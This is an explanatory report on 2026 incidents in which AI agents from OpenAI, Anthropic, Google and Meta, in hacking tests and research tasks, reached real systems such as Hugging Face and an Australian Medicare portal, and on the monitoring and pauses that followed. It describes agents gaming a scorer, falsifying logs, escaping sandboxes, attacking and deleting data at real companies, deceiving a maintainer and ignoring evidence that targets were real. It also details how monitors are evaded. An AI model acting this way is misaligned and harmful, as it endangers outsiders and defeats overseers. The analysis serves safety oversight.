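OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, worked on its premises for six days. OpenAI had planned two days, then invited them back twice with more data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings and was published on the same day as OpenAI's report. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

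The investigators had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. They could question OpenAI's researchers and request more data, but they could not search its systems themselves or run the research model. To check for gaps in the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

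OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board both before and during the attack, over 90% took part. Isolating agents from one another may have mattered as much as keeping them off the internet.

Wijk and colleagues report that early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had ranked as the main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the agents. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI intervened during the attack.

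#### What the agents were after

The investigators concluded that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted to learn how to fool an automated scorer, although OpenAI's July statement had described them as seeking the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the exercises. But they had also read the research paper on the ExploitGym benchmark, which led them to expect that a scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw. The paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through that flaw. The agents therefore hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked in test records stored at Hugging Face.

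OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks.

OpenAI's August publications differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The technical report still describes agents that were looking for solutions online. The shorter summary is closer to the investigators' view, and says that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. The difference affects the remedy, since hiding the answers better would hinder an agent that wants them, but an agent that wants to appear to have worked honestly has a motive to falsify the record of what it did.

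Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the recorded result of some action in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, although they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means different logs from the transcripts it supplied. However, the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning and discussed their plans in it quite openly, which makes OpenAI's result for chain-of-thought monitoring more believable, at least for these models.

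#### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The period excluded the message board's origins in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreement also didn't cover how well the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI responded. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings and the retrospective tests, apart from whatever its paid advisers checked privately.

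OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

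Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators said people could not have read them all in the time available. They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, Sol's summary did not make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no deliberate lies by these agents, but were not confident that they would have caught any.

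## OpenAI's monitoring of agents after the breach

On 18 August 2026, four weeks after it announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its agents during training and testing. The agents behind the breach had run without such a monitor. OpenAI now requires monitoring for similar tests. If staff have not dismissed one of the most serious alerts by a set deadline, the company expects them to pause the work.

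### What OpenAI monitored before

OpenAI already monitored the coding agents its staff use and its leading runs of reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It considered these its riskiest workloads because they could combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

OpenAI checked tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of a coding agent's sessions, in five months, according to IT Brief UK. None triggered the highest severity level, which the company reserves for rare problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this is a limited check because employees can only report what they notice.

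In an online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter writing as an OpenAI employee said that several monitors, some of them older models, check each trajectory. The commenter favoured using mainly the company's most powerful models as monitors, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI sees is mostly an obsession with completing the task, which would give an agent no obvious reason to cover for another.

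A model built to work alone for very long periods then showed the weakness of checking one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents that occurred after staff began using it. In one, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it also published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite a sandbox meant to prevent this. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same restrictions. In another, the model got past a scanner that had blocked its attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI concluded that a series of steps can each look acceptable and still lead to something nobody would have approved.

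OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the earlier ones had, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. That judgment seems generous, since in one missed case the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. OpenAI also gave no detection rate, and the model may not have repeated its misconduct in every replay.

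OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. The claim covered only monitored internal use of this model. During those weeks, unmonitored agents in OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face.

### How an alert reaches a person

OpenAI monitors agents in training runs with activation classifiers, which inspect the values a model computes internally as it generates each token. If the classifiers find signs of a problem, such as an agent reading login files that its task does not require, they pass the case to an automated investigator, which can escalate it to more sophisticated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and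 attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging the activity. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the system flagged its activity, even if everyone met their targets.

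SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as a requirement, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says the process halts immediately. OpenAI itself says teams are "expected to pause", which leaves more room for judgment. This still reverses the default of 27 June, when on-call staff let a run continue after an alert.

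Monitoring based on a model's written reasoning became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI also gets evidence from detectors that read the model's internal activity and investigators that check its actions.

### Coverage and cost

The new requirement applies to all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It would have covered the July hacking tests. For Astra alone, OpenAI went further on 7 August and required monitoring whenever the model runs with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's term for this, "universal monitoring".

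| | Internal coding monitor | July monitor | August system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Coding agents used by staff | Limited internal use of one long-running model | Training and tests with tools at Sol level or above; all Astra use with tools |
| Examines | Trajectories, with several monitors | The whole trajectory as it develops | Internal activity at every token, then actions, reasoning and the full sequence |
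| Who handles an alert | Safety and security teams | The user | Safety, security and research teams |

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the agents being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads. At that rate, if a set of tests costs $1 million in computing, monitoring it would cost roughly another $200,000. The staged design helps limit the cost because the most expensive investigators review only the cases that earlier stages escalate.

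### Rare violations and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. In an invented example, agents complete a million tasks in a month and commit a serious violation in 100 of them. The first detectors catch 98 of the violations but also flag 1% of the harmless tasks, which is 9,999, so only about 1 in 100 flags is correct.

The automated investigators then dismiss 95% of the harmless cases and keep 95% of the real ones. Staff receive 593 alerts, or about 20 a day, of which 93 are real and 500 are false. The system still misses seven violations. OpenAI could make the investigators stricter to reduce the false alarms, but it would probably miss more violations.

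The 30-minute rule makes false alarms more disruptive, because staff who can't dismiss an alert in time should pause the work even if it is legitimate. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its July monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. The earlier coding monitor raised fewer than one moderate alert for every 10,000 trajectories. Hacking tests are harder to monitor than coding because even permitted work in them looks like an attack.

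### The first pause

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tested and strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was prioritizing safety and alignment work. Its largest planned RL run was also on hold.

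This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made the work more urgent. In its own announcement, OpenAI attributed the urgency to both the breach and the evidence that Astra might be Critical.

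The timing suggests that the pause had more to do with the breach than with OpenAI's conclusion that it could not rule out Critical capability. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a later Fortune article that dates the pause to late July, and OpenAI did not reach that conclusion until early August. If the date is right, the company stopped training before its own threshold required it to.

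### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached an outside company's chatbot. A configuration error had left the agent with a limited connection, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, but staff didn't manually stop the training until two and a half hours later, Parekh reports, again citing Fortune.

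Detection took 15 minutes, well within the target OpenAI had set in August. It was also much faster than in July, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been back on the internet for eleven days before a security tool flagged their use of OpenAI's internal credentials.

The response improved much less. In July, staff began to stop the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In September, they responded in less than half that time. But if the September alert had the highest priority, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes of being paged unless they could show the alert was false. The delay could have been serious, since in July the agents read stored credentials before staff acted.

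A system that stopped agents automatically would avoid this delay. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, says its Sentry software can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary, according to IT-Online. Sentry runs on separate hardware that is invisible to the agent. Automatic stops work best when the rule is clear, such as a ban on contacting a particular server, because a vaguer rule would interrupt many legitimate runs. The boundary must also be configured correctly, because a tool that enforces it may not flag a connection that was left open by mistake.

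### The second pause

On 26 September OpenAI announced that it had again paused training on its most capable models until it had further safeguards and alignment improvements in place. The pause also covered internal inference, the company's own use of those models. OpenAI said it expected more pauses as its models became more capable.

OpenAI ended this pause on 1 October, resuming training and internal inference eleven days after stopping them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. These dates imply that the pause began on the day of the incident, so it was more than half over when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

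Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. After the Hugging Face breach, it had reduced the number of connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these remaining services. They also escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and communicated in ways the isolation should have prevented. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before resuming.

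OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and plans to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. This is a sensible response to the events of September, because even if a monitor detects an escape within minutes, the agent remains free until somebody stops it. Models in training also may not have completed the safety training that released models receive.

The exercise also tested the monitors. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors. This doesn't rule out that a capable agent could do so with more effort. In October, outside reviewers reported a weakness that could have kept hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring and its systems for shutting down runs.

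### Tens of thousands of past episodes

OpenAI has also had to examine what its agents did before the new monitoring existed. On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. According to Parekh's summary of the article, these included cases where agents bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes, took over websites, set up message boards, prompted themselves or tried to get around their monitors. Axios' sources said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

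The figure covers several companies' models and includes both real-world events and cases from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Failed attempts to evade a monitor also count. The figure therefore does not mean that agents broke into tens of thousands of organisations. It is unclear how Axios' sources separated one episode from the next, so the attack on Hugging Face could count as one episode or as about 700, one for each agent that took part.

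By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. That number is closer to the number affected, although it depends on how much of its review OpenAI had finished. Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged in September that the review was going more slowly than the company would have liked. He said the Hugging Face breach remained the most severe incident the company had found.

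The size of the backlog also shows how late monitoring limits OpenAI's response. An investigator who gets an alert during a run can pause the agent and inspect the machine it is using. Months later, the investigator may have only the logs, and it may be too late to prevent any harm.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases for training

Around the time of the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could browse the web and use apps by itself, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Access tiers would not have solved this problem because they only check customers.

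The decision was costly but did not stop the product line for long. By late November OpenAI was offering customers a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Developers have mostly made them for models they were about to release, but the May message board and the September escape both began in training, before any decision about release.

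According to IT-Online's summary, the technical argument in OpenAI's initial guidelines for frontier training rests on three safeguards. Alignment training should make the model unlikely to attempt a harmful action, containment should make it hard for the model to escape if it does attempt one, and monitoring should catch the attempt before it causes harm.

In the September incident, containment failed because of a configuration error, and the agent used a connection it was not supposed to have. Monitoring worked, but to claim that monitoring would prevent harm, OpenAI would also need to know what the agent could do in the two and a half hours before the run stopped. A safety case should therefore include staff response times, measured in realistic drills.

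It should also examine whether the safeguards could fail together, because their failures may not be independent. The persistence that leads an agent to try a forbidden route also makes it more likely to find a gap in its containment, and a model skilled at hacking may also be able to attack the monitor. If each of the three safeguards failed one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand if the failures were independent, but it could happen more often if they were linked.

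The guidelines also list operational practices, including approvals, audits, rules for escalating concerns and the ability to pause a run or roll it back. Before a run begins, staff might hold a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that it has gone badly wrong and explain why. OpenAI would also describe the risks that remain after its precautions. The practices on escalation and internal transparency address the clearest organisational failure before the Hugging Face breach, which was that early warnings did not reach the leaders who needed them.

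## Test agents that reached real systems at Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Within a day it had found three in which Claude had entered the systems of real companies. OpenAI, Meta and Google later confirmed related cases, all in test environments from one contractor, Irregular. Separately, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people and organisations. All of these agents already had an open internet connection, so none had to break out of a sandbox.

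### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) concerns capture-the-flag exercises in Irregular's environment. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but does not explain who misunderstood what.

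The false statement in the prompts that Claude was offline made the open internet connection more dangerous. Hacking exercises often include realistic websites and companies, so a model told it is offline has some reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents below in July and the fourth in September.

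| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Carried on until the session timed out |
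| Internal research model | Looked for other targets when it could not reach its own, and entered one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered third-party systems after its own target became unreachable | Had tried to abandon the task, but could not |

The July incidents affected three organisations. Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in impact because the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

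Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to carry out the search. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, it found more runs with internet access that the agent had missed, including the one in which the fourth incident occurred.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search was far broader than the first, and it found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. However, a model again did most of the reading, so the search carried the same risk of unnoticed mistakes as METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI.

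### Why nobody noticed for months

In July Anthropic dated the earliest incident to April. The fourth took place in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic already monitored its internal coding agents, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the runs had ended. Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work, since each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of activity. By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

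Irregular argues that such events are hard to find. It says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that existing monitors also flag most of the permitted work in a hacking test. This is a good explanation for missing an attack on the wrong target but a much weaker one for missing the open connection, because an engineer doesn't need to read the agent's work to check whether a supposedly offline machine can reach the internet.

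It is also unclear who was supposed to review the network logs. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic who was responsible for this and whether anyone had collected the logs. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had not answered, and added that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

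### Anthropic's revised explanation

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. In September it withdrew much of that argument and said the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow task.

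The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of each action from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such results as real only about 1% of the time.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with added clues that the internet was real. At one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with these clues, compared with about 11% without them. It was still about as likely to attack. It reliably abandoned its original plan only when Anthropic stated unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A mistaken belief that the internet was simulated therefore does not fully explain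 what the model did.

The internal research model stopped its attack without prompting, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model usually continued, so the original outcome may have been luck.

A simulated exercise with no permitted solution gives Anthropic better evidence of improvement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. The models took such actions only when they had decided, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake.

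Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that taught it to respect limits, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released a version trained without them, which employees had found much more usable. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake and that it probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. This access is broader than what OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research.

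### The cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google

On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular. The site had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This was separate from the Hugging Face breach.

Meta confirmed its case the next day. Reuters (2026) reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company after the testing partner mistakenly gave it internet access. The real company again shared its name with the fictional target, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the company's internal systems. Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party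 Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, reports that Meta told the BBC it would publish more once it had established the facts.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. One company had the same name as the test's fictional target. Gemini entered the other two companies' systems with credentials it had found in public online records. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that Google had made sure the three companies knew what had happened.

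Google says Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems, and the isolation meant to keep it out had failed.

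### What Irregular acknowledges

All four developers say the incidents happened in tests at Irregular, and the firm acknowledges that its environment had internet access by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from mid-August, explains that the company's engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional and that their check missed a real web domain. The instructions gave the target's internal addresses, and the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs but targeted the real domain in a handful.

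Irregular says all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. An open connection could explain all the July incidents, but the clash of names explains only one. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Woodward also objected that Irregular had given no dates and nothing an outsider could check. Irregular did not say how many incidents occurred in total.

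The accounts also differ on whether the connection was a technical error. A source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, Irregular's engineers could have checked the settings and found them as expected while Anthropic kept telling Claude it was offline. A written agreement on the setup would have helped more than another technical check. Irregular says it has fixed the known faults and plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

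### AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It ran seven models 122 times across the two ranges.

In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that AISI had not sanctioned. AISI's figures imply the following split between models:

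| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to causing it and that vigilant people had stopped them.

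The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

### Why 10 in 122 is not a product failure rate

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but AISI measured that rate under test conditions. It had asked the agents to hack, removed the classifiers that protect released products and given the agents an open connection. Most customers ask for other work, such as repairing a spreadsheet, and their agents run with the safeguards on, so the 8% figure doesn't show how often customers' tasks would end in an attack on a stranger.

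Some of AISI's prompts also contained an error that led agents to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its intended scope. The error does not fully explain their behavior, because agents acted the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The runs were also not independent. Later agents reused what an earlier one had left online, so one agent's misconduct could make another's more likely. The 19 actions are even less suitable for calculating a rate, because one agent took most of them in a single sustained effort.

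The comparison between models is more informative because Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the same experiment. Mythos 5 overstepped in roughly one in five runs, and Sol in one of 35. The exact gap is uncertain because the runs were linked, but Mythos 5 was also unusually prone to attacking outsiders in Anthropic's own simulations.

### Separating the causes

Irregular's test agents had internet access by mistake, at least from the developers' point of view. AISI deliberately gave its agents access because it had judged this acceptable for earlier models, and it says it did not reconsider that choice quickly enough as models improved.

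| | Tests at Irregular | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Responsible for isolation | Irregular, which built the environment; the developer shared responsibility for checking it | AISI |
| Limits given to the agent | Anthropic's prompts said there was no internet but set no limits on where to search | No instruction against using the internet or deceiving people |
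| Monitoring | Did not catch the activity during the runs | General security monitoring, which caught it after up to three days |

The developers share responsibility for what happened at Irregular because of the models they supplied. Anthropic provided unreleased models without their usual cyber safeguards, so it had good reason to verify that the environment was sealed. It has said it will approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

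Closing the connection would have prevented all the Irregular incidents. At AISI, it would also have blocked the tool downloads the agents needed, but AISI could have limited them to approved sites. It already used such controls in its other tests and is now adding them to its cyber ranges, along with live monitoring and checks that each exercise has a permitted solution.

Clearer scope instructions would have helped, but they can't replace isolation. In one of Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. In a run of more than a thousand steps, an instruction in the opening prompt may be much less effective by the time the agent finds a real target.

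### Anthropic's changes by 31 August

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own cyber tests, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Both kinds of cyber test had resumed by 31 August, but some training environments had yet to be manually reviewed.

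Anthropic's most important addition is a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In OpenAI's August system, staff decide whether to pause. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes.

Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

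- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each one.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close supervision, and report any way out.
- Confirm that each exercise has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it leaves that scope.

Testers should also phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. A statement that there is no internet access would then be false, as it was in all four incidents.

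In Anthropic's tests on the incidents, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

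## The Medicare portal breach and late disclosure of agent incidents

The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government server on 18 June 2026 had been assigned to research public spending on medicine, whereas the agents in the previous cases were taking hacking tests. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The breach did little harm compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but the delay is better documented because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them.

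### What the agent reached

The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's universal health insurance programme. When the site rejected its requests, the agent used a flaw in the public interface to get into the server without an account or password.

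OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a means of regaining access. The portal holds statistics and does not process claims or store patients' details, according to 24tv.ua's *AI-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий портал Австралії та отримав доступ до закритих даних*. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, compared the portal's data to information behind a fence and said the government keeps its most important security secrets in a fortress.

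OpenAI's models also visited the websites of the institute, Victoria's health department and New South Wales's crime statistics bureau. Marles described these visits as ordinary and said the agent had obtained only public information. His description is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt at the institute, and it is milder than the apology in OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which says the company's models accessed government "websites", in the plural, in ways they were not authorised to.

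According to OpenAI's apology, the incidents happened during internal training and evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that this one occurred while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, and Information Age adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Because the agent was not a product, identity checks and access tiers were irrelevant. Live monitoring could have helped, but OpenAI learned of the breach only by reviewing old records, so if a monitor was running, it did not lead anyone to act.

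### From discovery to notice

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. The email to Services Australia followed at 2.42 am on 10 September.

The 84-day figure mixes two time zones. The breach happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. By Australian dates, OpenAI took 54 days to detect the breach and another 29 to report it, or 83 in all.

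OpenAI has given two explanations for the 29-day delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the company's statement, says OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Sam Altman met Marles on 1 September and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, but neither accounts for this omission, and it is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach.

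The five-paragraph email went to an inbox where the public can report security problems. It described a "security vulnerability" that "an OpenAI model" had identified, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A reader could have taken it for an ordinary tip about a software flaw.

### Two weeks inside the government

Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday its security staff began to strengthen the system and check whether the flaw was real. They confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, the same day.

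The news spread slowly within the government. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, learned of the breach on 17 September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although OpenAI had offered them in its first message. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

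Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after it happened. The government had received OpenAI's email 14 days earlier. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion. The next day the government announced a taskforce, which would also consider whether OpenAI was criminally liable.

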